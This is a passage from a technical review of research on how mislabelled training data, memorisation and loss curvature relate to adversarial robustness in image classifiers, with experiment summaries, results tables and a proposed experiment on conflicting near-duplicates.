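If labels are ±1, 5% of them are wrong and Lr = 0.2, the gap is at least 0.15. Moving a training input by r changes the output by at most Lr, so the worst-case training error is at most (Lr)², while no function can have an error below σ² on new noisy labels. The guaranteed gap is largest for the smoothest functions and exists even at r = 0. It therefore comes mainly from noise in the test labels and is weak evidence of fragility under attack.

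More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on L from this gap. For all bounded functions with Lipschitz constant L, they recover the order n^(1/d). For functions with a small worst-case error, their bound depends on r. If these functions interpolate the data and n is large, the bound is of order n^(1/d) when r is well below n^(−1/d), and of order σ/r when r is well above it. They interpret this as a change in how the Lipschitz constant scales, but the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues applies at every r, because the restricted functions also belong to the larger class. The weaker bound at large r comes from the method of proof and does not mean that a smoother fit is possible.

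## Experiments that change the labels and measure robustness

The theorems about label noise guarantee a large adversarial risk only for training sets far larger than any collection of photographs. Experiments can show whether label noise also harms robustness with smaller training sets. The experiments that add wrong labels and then attack the network date from 2020 to 2022, and they use small images and networks that are small by today's standards. The 2026 studies below address related questions but do not repeat these experiments.

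Most of these experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in small steps that raise the loss and moves it back whenever it exceeds a chosen distance from the original. The adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after the attack. The attack can fail to find changes that cause errors, so the true adversarial risk may be higher.

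### Random wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a share of the MNIST training images and trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They varied this share and the ℓ∞ attack radius but kept the architecture and the 60 passes through the data fixed. As the share grew, adversarial error rose sharply, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Repeated runs gave almost the same curves.

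A label drawn at random from ten classes is correct one time in ten, so relabelling 20% of the images makes η about 0.18. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, distinguish the fraction relabelled from the fraction mislabelled in 89 runs on MNIST. They study memorisation, not robustness. They measured how much information a network's predictions carry about the recorded label beyond the true class. It rose on the training images as the network fitted their wrong labels, but stayed near zero on held-out images with newly drawn wrong labels. The network had therefore memorised individual images rather than learned a pattern in the errors.

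Sanyal and colleagues trained DenseNet121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, on CIFAR-10. It reached 80% adversarial error at a radius of 0.001 or 0.004, depending on the label noise. The larger radius is only one step on a pixel's 256-level brightness scale. Comparing noise rates requires such small radii because, at the usual radius of 0.031, Yang and colleagues' normally trained network misclassified every attacked image even without added noise, so wrong labels could not have raised its error.

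A simpler experiment by Sanyal and colleagues comes closest to varying the distance between conflicting inputs. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel. They flipped a share of the labels, trained a network with four fully connected layers, and attacked it with 400 PGD steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 64/255. Two examples made from the same picture are about 40σ apart in ℓ₂, so a smaller σ brings conflicting examples closer together.

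With low σ², the network could not fit the flipped labels, so its training error stayed high, while its test and adversarial errors stayed low. With larger σ², it could use the pixel noise to tell the examples apart, and it fitted every label. Test error then rose with the share of flipped labels, and adversarial error rose more. At σ² = 1, test error remained close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error increased considerably, so overfitting was benign only for test error.

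The failure to fit very close examples agrees with how slowly the small linear network learned a close pair. The adversarial error at σ² = 1 is harder to explain, because two examples from the same picture then typically differ by about 4.7 at some pixel, or by the full range of 1 if pixel values are clipped. Sanyal and colleagues reason that an attacker moves an image towards a nearby mislabelled example. An attack with a radius of 0.25 cannot cover that distance, so the misclassified region must extend well beyond the mislabelled example itself. This fits Paleka and Sanyal's proposal that training favours interpolating functions with wide misclassified regions.

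Sanyal and colleagues also plotted the activations in the network's last hidden layer. Attacked images of a 0 that the network classified as a 1 lay close to training images of a 0 mislabeled as a 1. Closeness in these features does not imply closeness in pixels. After 20 iterations, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones. After 160, it had fitted them all, and the attack produced far more adversarial examples. The data and architecture were the same at both times, so this is evidence that fitting the wrong labels contributed to the vulnerability, although longer training also changes the function in other ways.

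### Human labelling errors

Paleka and Sanyal compared human labelling errors, which are not random, with uniformly random ones. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three people had labelled each image and a majority vote decided the label. About 9% of the resulting labels are wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, to fit every label in each of three sets: the original labels, the human labels, and labels with uniformly random errors at the same rate as the human ones. Then they attacked each network with ℓ∞ PGD at a range of radii.

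On both datasets, random errors reduced robustness more than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted about 4,500 human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The architecture, images and number of wrong labels were the same for both kinds of error, so the difference must come from which images were mislabeled or which wrong labels they were given.

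Paleka and Sanyal favour the first explanation. The CIFAR-10 images that people mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than average, which suggests that few other images resemble them. This is similar to Paleka and Sanyal's example in which noise is confined to rare inputs.

The second explanation is still possible, because a high memorisation score can also mean that an image is ambiguous. People tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Such an error may only shift a boundary that was already close to the image, whereas a random error can put a truck label on an image surrounded by frog images. One could distinguish between the explanations by keeping the same mislabelled images and replacing each human error with a random one. Under either explanation, experiments with random labels probably overstate the harm that wrong labels do in ordinary datasets.

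### Wrong labels under adversarial training

If fitting wrong labels harms robustness, training that produces robust networks might leave some of those labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of MNIST. Normal training fitted every label. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 left 997 training images misclassified, and 994 of these had random labels. They conclude that robust training ignores label noise.

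Of MNIST's 60,000 training images, 9,000 received random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels were wrong. The adversarially trained network was highly selective in which labels it did not fit, but it must still have fitted roughly seven eighths of the wrong ones.

Sanyal and colleagues also found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 that normal training fitted but adversarial training did not. They did this by inspecting the training errors of the adversarially trained networks. This search cannot find mislabelled images that adversarial training did fit, so it does not show how often adversarial training fits wrong labels.

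Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2021) for the broader claim that adversarial training does not memorise label noise. Zhu and colleagues also used attacks to find wrong labels. According to a later version of the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), their method separates clean from noisy examples by the number of PGD steps. The two-point bound gives a reason to expect this to work when a mislabelled image lies close to correctly labelled ones, because an attack should then need only a few steps to cross the boundary between them.

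A very different result comes from Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They replaced all CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, with ten attack steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or 0.031. They compared two forms of adversarial training. PGD training minimises the loss on attacked images only. A method called TRADES minimises

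loss on the original image + β × (largest divergence between the predictions for the original and an attacked image),

with β = 6 in this experiment.

With true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without attacks. With random labels, TRADES still reached almost 100% in both cases, but PGD training did not converge. Dong and colleagues saw the same difference on other datasets and architectures. Changing the number of attack steps, the optimiser or the radius did not make PGD training converge. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout did not stop TRADES from fitting the random labels.

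The order of learning explains the contrast. During the first 25 passes through the data, TRADES fitted the random labels on the original images, but its accuracy on attacked images did not rise. It extended the labels to the surrounding inputs later. PGD training has no such first stage, and its gradients are unstable because a small change in the weights can change which perturbed image has the highest loss, making the gradient jump. Dong and colleagues proved that this gradient can change by up to 2rK more than the gradient of the ordinary loss, where r is the attack radius and K is the rate at which the weight gradient changes with the input.

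They confirmed the explanation by starting with the ordinary loss and gradually shifting to the loss on attacked images. With this change, PGD training also fitted the random labels, so its earlier failure was due to optimisation, not a lack of capacity.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to fit, and how many remain unfitted depends on the noise rate, the loss, the radius and probably the length of training. PGD training fitted most of the wrong labels in the MNIST experiment too. Dong and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test accuracy grows steadily with the noise rate until training fails, as one would expect from a network that fits more and more wrong labels. The choice of loss does not fully explain the differences, because TRADES also failed to fit the mislabelled images that Sanyal and colleagues had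 identified.

The radius matters because robust memorisation requires differently labelled images to lie at least 2r apart. This distance is 0.6 in the MNIST experiment and only 0.063 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Random labels differ in nine out of ten pairs of images, so the success of TRADES implies that few CIFAR-10 images lie within 0.063 of each other. A handful of closer pairs among 50,000 images would barely affect an accuracy of almost 100%, so the experiment provides little evidence about very close conflicting pairs. The network is also not a robust classifier in the usual sense, because the label it keeps constant around a training image is usually wrong.

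### Penalising memorisation

Becker and colleagues took a more direct approach by penalising memorisation and then attacking the network. Their extra layer predicts the random label assigned to each training image, and their regulariser penalises the rest of the network when this layer predicts correctly. This discourages features that identify single images. They trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with and without the penalty and attacked both versions at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

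| Attack | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| PGD | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| PGD towards chosen wrong classes, with adaptive steps (APGDT) | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Accuracy under attack rose by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, no more than accuracy without an attack did. Much of the gain may therefore come from better classification in general. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under PGD rose from about 24.8% to 26.3%, and the share under APGDT rose from 26.3% to 27.0%. Although the attack radius was only an eighth of the usual one, PGD removed roughly three quarters of the accuracy with or without the penalty.

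The penalty did not eliminate memorisation entirely. When Becker and colleagues applied it at the last layer, the network memorised more in its earlier layers. Their attack tests used the original ImageNet labels, so the result concerns memorisation in general, not the fitting of wrong labels. In a separate experiment with 10% label noise, the penalty lowered accuracy on the wrong training labels and left it high on the correct ones. Attacking those networks would test more directly whether leaving wrong labels unfitted improves robustness.

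An older result weakens the case for a general link. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, gave random labels to half of CIFAR-10 and trained many networks on it, with different architectures, learning rates and loss functions. They found no correlation between the share of wrong labels a network had fitted and the success rate after 1,000 iterations of SimBA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Some networks fitted few wrong labels but were vulnerable to the attack, while others fitted many and withstood it.

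Sanyal and colleagues changed the labels while keeping the network fixed, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues compared different networks trained on the same labels. Architecture and loss function affect robustness in many ways, which could hide an effect of memorisation in the second comparison. The success rate after a fixed number of iterations is also only a rough substitute for adversarial distance. The missing correlation shows that resistance to label noise is a poor guide to robustness for choosing between different networks, but it does not show that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

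### Removing and softening labels

Removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues trained three fully connected networks on clusters of points in the plane, with no label noise. The networks learned much simpler boundaries than the nearest-neighbour rule, and these ran unnecessarily close to the data. Adversarial training on clean data produced more complex boundaries and larger margins.

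More detailed labels can also improve robustness when the existing labels are correct. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and added up its outputs within each of the dataset's 20 broader classes. At every attack radius they tried, this model had lower adversarial error on the broad classes than a ResNet-50 trained normally on only the broad labels.

The experiment with human errors, read in reverse, also shows the effect of cleaning labels. Replacing CIFAR-10's human labels with the original ones corrects about 9% of them, but Paleka and Sanyal's curves show that this hardly improves robustness. Correcting the same number of random errors helped more.

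In adversarial training, an attacked image keeps the label of the original even when the attack has moved it towards another class. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this as a hidden source of label noise. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that a label with full certainty is wrong for some attacked images, even if it is right for the originals. They use this to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training. In support, they found that robust overfitting disappears when the attack radius is small, and that two independently trained networks largely agreed on which training images have a high loss under attack.

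They then compared ways of removing or softening such labels. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, and the "best" column is for the point in training with the highest accuracy under PGD.

| Method | What it does | Final accuracy, no attack | Best accuracy, AutoAttack | Final accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
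| PGD training | Keeps all labels | 84.8% | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| Co-teaching | Two networks select training examples for each other | 82.2% | 49.6% | 48.5% |
| Label smoothing | Gives the other classes some probability | 85.2% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Temporal ensembling | Keeps predictions close to an average of earlier ones | 82.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| KD-SWA | Learns from other networks' predictions and averages weights | 85.3% | 50.4% | 49.8% |

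Filtering with co-teaching prevents most of the late decline. Dong and colleagues prefer temporal ensembling, which keeps all the examples, and attribute co-teaching's lower accuracy to the loss of training data. The CIFAR-10 labels were the original ones, so co-teaching probably left out many difficult but correctly labelled images. Temporal ensembling has the highest figure in the "best" column, but at the end of training KD-SWA is slightly ahead, and its ordinary accuracy is 2.5 points higher.

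Soft labels are of limited help when a photograph is truly ambiguous. If both copies of the child's photograph are labelled "half girl, half baby", the network can fit them without a steep slope between them, but the best prediction puts both on the decision boundary. A softer label increases the adversarial distance only if it still favours one class or stops the network from fitting an error.

Methods that avoid fitting difficult examples also fail to fit rare, correctly labelled ones. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-10 images that adversarial training failed to fit had unusually high memorisation scores. Some closely resembled test images that the robust network got wrong and the normal network got right. As the ℓ₂ training radius rose from 0 to 0.25 and then to 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy on unperturbed training images fell from 99.98% to 97.23% and then to 86.03%. Its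 test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 92.77% and then to 81.62%.

When Becker and colleagues applied their penalty to a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Correcting labels by hand avoids this problem because the rare examples stay in the training set. Near-duplicates are convenient candidates for such checks, since different labels on two almost identical images are a sign of a possible error, and nobody has to judge how difficult the images are.

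### An experiment that varies the distance

None of these experiments both varies the distance δ between conflicting inputs and measures adversarial distance. In the experiment with two source pictures, changing σ moves every training and test example, and Sanyal and colleagues attacked at a single radius. The experiments on real images vary the noise rate but do not control how far each mislabeled image is from the nearest correctly labeled one.

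A suitable test could start with a few hundred CIFAR-10 images that have no close neighbours. For each image, the experimenter would add one altered copy with a wrong label at ℓ∞ distance δ, and train the same network on versions of the dataset with δ between 0.002 and 0.2. The source images, the direction of each alteration, the number of wrong labels and the training schedule would stay fixed. A control version would contain the same copies with correct labels, to separate the effect of the conflicting labels from the effect of the extra images. Another control would use exact duplicates.

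After training, the experimenter would check whether the network fits both labels in each pair and search for the smallest input change that alters each prediction. Attacks give an upper bound on the size of this change, and a certificate based on the Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound. The two-point bound already limits the sum of the two sizes in a fitted pair. The experiment would show how small δ must be before ordinary training fails to fit the pair, and which of the two inputs is closer to the boundary.

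The experimenter would also need to measure adversarial distance for correctly labelled test images at various distances from each pair. If adversarial distance shrinks only for images within about δ of a pair, a few conflicts will hardly change the network's overall adversarial risk. If it also shrinks for images much farther away, as it would if the misclassified regions were wide, the same few conflicts could raise that risk much more.

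## Curvature measurements in trained networks

Fitting two close inputs with different labels requires a steep function, so curvature gives indirect evidence of how the distance between conflicting inputs affects a real network. Experiments with added label noise do not show this. Some researchers find high curvature where networks have memorised, while others find low curvature. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears when studies are separated by whether they varied the weights or the input, and whether they used the loss on one example or the average over many.

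One formula helps in comparing them. Take a ReLU network with two classes and cross-entropy loss, and let p be the probability of one class at some input. A small change to the input, or to the weights of one layer, changes the log-odds f linearly. The curvature of the loss on that example, in the direction of the change, is then

p(1 − p) × (slope of f in that direction)².

The factor p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 1/4 on the decision boundary and approaches zero as the network becomes certain. The recorded label does not appear in the formula, so the curvature of the loss can be as low around a confident error as around a confident correct prediction.

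### Sharpness on two circles

Mason-Williams and colleagues studied sharpness, the curvature of the average loss with respect to the weights, in a three-layer network trained to classify 100 points on two concentric circles, one circle per class. In one series of runs, they randomised a share of the labels, from 0.0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In another, they kept the labels correct and varied the scale factor, which is the inner radius divided by the outer one, over the same range. If the outer radius is 1, the gap between the classes shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Every setting used the same 100 random initialisations and the same order of training examples.

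The experiments used two measures of sharpness that do not change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how the loss responds when all weights grow in proportion. Relative flatness, which despite its name is larger for sharper minima, combines the size of the last layer's weights with the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights.

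With random labels, the boundaries became tight and irregular, test accuracy generally fell, and both measures were far higher than without noise. Both measures also rose as the circles moved closer together, even though those networks classified all training and test points correctly. A sharp minimum therefore does not prove memorisation, since close but correctly labelled classes can also produce one. The same was true of the small linear network, whose balanced solution had a sharpness of 2/δ regardless of why the labels differed.

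Random labels still had a much larger effect, by orders of magnitude for relative flatness. The distance between differently labelled points is unlikely to explain this. Fifty evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are 0.13 apart, so random labels create conflicts at about the same distance as a scale factor of 0.9 does. A smooth ring can separate the two circles, but random labels force the boundary to weave between neighbours on the same circle. The networks also trained for 20,000 passes through the data when any labels were random and only 300 otherwise, so part of the jump between no noise and 10% noise may come from longer training.

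On image datasets, sharpness was an even poorer guide. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation (a method designed to find flat minima) often reached sharper minima than networks trained without them, but also often had better test accuracy and were more robust to corruptions such as JPEG compression. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not measure robustness to adversarial attacks.

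### Opposing signals

In the small linear network, the loss was sharpest along the weight on the coordinate that the two inputs shared. Rosenfeld and Risteski found something similar in full-size networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on the whole training set, recorded the loss on every image, and picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen most. Many of these belonged to groups that shared a strong feature but had different labels. For example, planes and some other objects often appear against a bright blue sky. A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other images with sky.

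Early in training, the network balances these groups by predicting roughly how often a picture with sky shows a plane. The weights that achieve this balance lie on the floor of a narrow valley in the loss, and moving them towards either wall raises the loss of one group. As training amplifies the features the network uses, the same weight change has a larger effect on the output, and the valley narrows. Once its sharpness exceeds 2/γ, where γ is the step size, gradient descent swings from wall to wall. The losses of the two groups alternate with growing amplitude until the total loss spikes. The network then either relies less on the sky or jumps to a different valley.

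To check this account, Rosenfeld and Risteski gave the network a plain sky-coloured image during training. The network's predicted probability of "plane" settled quickly and then began to oscillate, while its internal response to the image grew rapidly and later declined. In another network, trained with steps too small to cause oscillation, the response to such features kept growing. Rosenfeld and Risteski also proved that, in a two-layer linear network, a rare opposing signal makes sharpness at least proportional to the signal's strength, even though the best solution ignores the signal.

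A conflicting pair is an extreme opposing signal, because the two inputs are identical except for a few pixels. Most opposing signals are much milder. For example, images of a plane and a bird against the same sky can be far apart in pixel space, and both labels are correct. The network can learn shapes that distinguish them without a steep slope, so the two-point bound does not imply a short adversarial distance. Much of the influence of opposing groups also comes from features of unusually large magnitude, which a conflicting pair may lack.

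Rosenfeld and Risteski's closest match to a conflicting pair came from a small network trained to fit a curve at evenly spaced points, where the opposing groups were neighbouring stretches of the input. In their image experiments, they sorted images into groups by eye and did not measure adversarial distance. Their work helps explain how conflicts shape training, but not how much conflicting pairs contribute to the sharpness of an image classifier.

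### Input curvature at single images

Garg and colleagues kept the weights fixed and measured input curvature at each training image. Their score is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the input. Computing the full matrix would take too much computation, so they estimated the score by randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 0.001, measuring how much the input gradient changed, and averaging the squared change over ten shifts. They then averaged the score over all of training.

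To test the score, they changed between 1% and 10% of the labels at random and trained a ResNet-18 until it had fitted them. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Chance level is 50%. Confident Learning, the comparison method, looks for labels that disagree with the predictions of networks trained on other parts of the data.

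| Dataset | Wrong labels | Input curvature | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 84.6% |

The scores also resembled Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because two unrelated sets of mostly positive numbers also have a positive cosine similarity.

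Duplicates with different labels had some of the highest curvatures, but duplicates with the same label did not stand out. The formula above explains this, since one-to-one conflicts between exact duplicates keep p at one half, so p(1 − p) stays at its maximum throughout training, while fitting conflicting labels on near-duplicates requires a steep slope. With weight decay, few conflicting duplicates remained near the top of the curvature ranking, probably because weight decay limits the slope.

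The average over training matters because curvature at the training images rises and then falls. On CIFAR-100, it grew until the network began to overfit, around the 20th pass through the data, and then declined. By that stage the network has fitted most labels, and further training mainly raises the probabilities it assigns to them, which flattens the loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. In the small linear network with δ = 0.01, the largest input curvature is about 17,600 when the probability of each recorded label is 0.92. It falls to 8,400 at 0.99 and to 1,900 at 0.999, although the slope keeps increasing. The boundary stays 0.005 from both inputs throughout, so low curvature at the end of training does not mean the boundary is far away.

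Curvature at held-out images kept rising throughout training. This suggests that the network became more sensitive to small changes in those images, but Garg and colleagues did not test this with adversarial attacks.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. Average curvature at the training images rose as these models began to reproduce them. It did not fall again, plausibly because their squared-error loss lacks the factor p(1 − p). Once copying was widespread, however, an image's own curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it. These models have no labels that could conflict, but the result suggests that one image's curvature is not an exact measure of how strongly a network has memorised it.

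### Memorised content in flat weight directions

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the apparently opposite finding that memorised content lies mainly in the weight directions with the lowest curvature.

Their measure is based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a network's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights, averaged over many inputs. They approximated it for each weight matrix from two smaller matrices, one for the correlations among the layer's inputs and one for those among the gradients at its outputs. A direction in the weights combines one eigenvector from each, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. In a few layers, they kept only the directions of highest curvature, which accounted for 60% of the total curvature in a language model and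 75% in a vision transformer.

The language model, OLMo-2 7B, had been able to complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. After the edit it completed 3.4%. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The vision transformer bears more directly on wrong labels, because Merullo and colleagues had trained it on ImageNet with 10% random labels:

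| Vision transformer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the random label of a mislabelled training image | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Predicts the true label of such an image | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on held-out images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

Deleting the flat directions removed useful knowledge as well as mistakes. The edited language model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. Recall fell most for rare facts, which agrees with Feldman's argument that fitting rare examples can be useful.

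Merullo and colleagues use averaging to reconcile their result with high curvature at single examples. Suppose that one of 50,000 examples is memorised and has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction where the others have none. The average curvature in that direction is 1,000/50,000 = 0.02. In a direction where every example has a curvature of 1, the average is 1. The memorised example's direction is therefore 1,000 times sharper than the shared direction for that example, but 50 times flatter on average.

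The same calculation applies to a conflicting pair. At δ = 0.01, the balanced small network had a largest eigenvalue of 200 when trained on the pair alone. If a larger network fitted the pair with a hidden unit active for no other example, the pair would add only 200 × 2/50,000 = 0.008 to the curvature of the average loss. Such a pair could therefore go undetected in a measurement of average sharpness.

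This argument does not account for every difference between the studies, because Garg and colleagues varied the input and Merullo and colleagues varied the weights. Ma and Ying's inequality only loosely connects input gradients to weight gradients. The argument also assumes that memorised examples use mostly separate directions, which later work tested.

### Do memorised examples use separate directions?

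In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of a ResNet-20 instead of approximating it. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images was close to its maximum, but the network recognised less than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they restored directions, so the directions in that layer did not separate memorised images from ordinary ones.

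Mislabelled photographs were harder to separate. With 10% wrong labels, correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed in the same ratio throughout the first layer's spectrum. Deleting flat directions still affected the wrong labels more than the right ones in some layers, and it restored some of the true labels. When Bernstein and colleagues treated all layers together, the separation was clear if they averaged the Fisher matrix over correctly labelled images only, but it broke down if they included the mislabelled ones. Excluding those images requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

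A likely reason is that the Fisher matrix uses the network's own predictions and ignores the recorded labels. An image of a frog labelled "truck" activates the same early features as any other frog image, whereas random noise does not. By this reasoning, a mislabelled near-duplicate should be especially hard to isolate, since its features are almost identical to those of its correctly labelled copy.

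Bernstein and colleagues also deleted the sharpest directions for one image at a time. After they did this for a mislabelled image, the network gave that image its true label more often than its wrong one. With nine directions deleted, the network still reproduced 99.8% of the wrong labels on other mislabelled images. This supports the idea that each wrong label depends on directions that matter little to other images. By contrast, deleting nine directions for one noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images to 75.6%. Noise images must therefore share directions, and these are flat on average because noise images make up only 1% of the data.

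In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) used a measure that does depend on the recorded labels. They took the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the last layer's weights and calculated the effective rank of these gradients. The effective rank reflects how widely the gradients spread over different directions, and equals m if they vary equally in m directions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 28.9 with clean labels and at 97.1 with 60% wrong labels. It rose while the network was fitting the wrong labels and fell afterwards, much as input curvature did.

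They then removed examples one by one to see how much each had added to the rank at its peak. With half the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 largest contributors were mislabelled. With human labelling errors, which affected about 40% of the images, 94% were. The ranking was much less informative beyond the top, with an AUROC of 0.61 for the human errors.

These results support the view that wrong labels strengthen directions that are otherwise weak. Bathula and Joshi also showed that difficulty alone does not explain the effect, since correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing. But their high loss means that the network had not yet fitted them, so a fairer comparison would use rare, correctly labelled images that it had already memorised.

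The following table compares what these studies measured.

| Study | What varies | Examples included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Weights | Average over the training set | High for random labels and for close classes |
| Garg and colleagues | Input | One image, averaged over training | High for mislabelled and conflicting images |
| Merullo and colleagues | Weights | Average over many inputs | Memorised content in flat directions |
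| Bernstein and colleagues | Weights, layer by layer | Average, and single images | Noise images in flat directions; wrong labels only partly |
| Bathula and Joshi | Last-layer weights | Spread of gradients across examples | Wider while the network fits wrong labels |

### Flat at the training points, wrong nearby

None of these measurements is an adversarial distance. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a link between the two. They divide a network into a feature extractor φ, which turns an input x into a list of numbers, and a last layer with weights w. The derivation replaces a change to the input with a change to w:

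1. Suppose φ has Lipschitz constant L and its output always has length at least b. Moving the input by at most r then changes the features by at most Lr, which is at most Lr/b of their length.
2. The last layer is linear, so some change to w, of relative size at most Lr/b, has the same effect on the output as this change in the features.
3. The loss can therefore rise only as much as it would under that change to w. Its rise consists of a gradient term, a curvature term and a remainder.
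4. At a minimum, they set the gradient term to zero. The rise in loss is then at most

 L²r²κ/(2b²) + Cr³.

Here κ is the squared size of w times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for w, and C depends on L, b and the size of the last layer. A prediction must be correct when the loss is below ln 2, because the true class then has a probability above one half. For an input whose loss is below ln 2, the bound therefore gives a radius within which no adversarial example exists. A smaller κ increases this radius, but the Cr³ term limits how large it can get.

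The fourth step fails for exact duplicates with different labels, because their gradients are zero only on average. Opazo found the same gap in another certificate. Keeping the gradient term, as Walter and colleagues do in their more general inequality, fixes the problem in both certificates but makes the guaranteed radius much smaller for such duplicates.

Even where the bound holds, it covers only a neighbourhood of the input at which someone measured κ. For cross-entropy, Walter and colleagues derived

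κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ(x)‖² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. This is close to zero wherever the network is very confident, whether or not it is right. They also showed that, in ReLU networks made of linear, convolutional and batch-normalisation layers, the earlier layers inherit their curvature from the last one. Confidence therefore makes the loss look flat in all the weights.

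In PGD attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the curvature κ rose during the first few steps, peaked near the decision boundary, and fell almost to zero as the attack reached inputs that the network misclassified with high confidence. Adversarial examples can therefore lie in regions as flat as those around the training images.

A conflicting pair shows how close together such regions can be. Suppose the small linear network gives each recorded label a probability of 0.999 and the inputs are 0.01 apart. At both inputs p(1 − p) is about 0.001, but halfway between them it is 0.25, so the curvature there is 250 times higher. The loss is nearly flat at both training points, yet each lies 0.005 from the boundary and 0.01 from a confident prediction of the other class. The result is consistent with the theorem because the slope must be at least 1,381, which requires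 a large L or large last-layer weights and makes the guaranteed radius correspondingly small.

Walter and colleagues also made networks flatter without retraining them, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant. For two classes and a prediction of p = 0.99, multiplying the weights by five raises ‖w‖² by a factor of 25 but lowers p(1 − p) by a factor of about 90 million. In their experiments, larger constants widened the region around each image where the loss hardly changed under a weak attack, but beyond that region the loss rose sharply. If the layer has no bias term, this scaling does not move the decision boundary, so the adversarial distance stays the same however flat the loss becomes. Detecting a boundary between two near-duplicates therefore requires examining the network's predictions between them, not only the curvature at the two images.

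## How often near-duplicates disagree in real datasets

A boundary between two near-duplicates matters in practice only if real datasets contain such pairs with different labels. Researchers who measured pixel distances between classes found almost none, but others who searched for copies of the same picture found conflicting labels in several datasets. Both results can be true because a copy can be far from its original in pixel distance, and a few conflicts among many thousands of images are easy to disregard.

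### Pixel distances between classes

In each of four datasets, Yang and colleagues found the distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label, using exact search in the ℓ∞ norm. They took the smallest of these distances as the dataset's separation. They did the same for the test images, comparing each one with the training set. One of the datasets was Restricted ImageNet, a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes, such as cat and dog.

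| Dataset | Training images | Usual attack radius r | Separation within the training set | Separation between test and training sets | Separation within the training set, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
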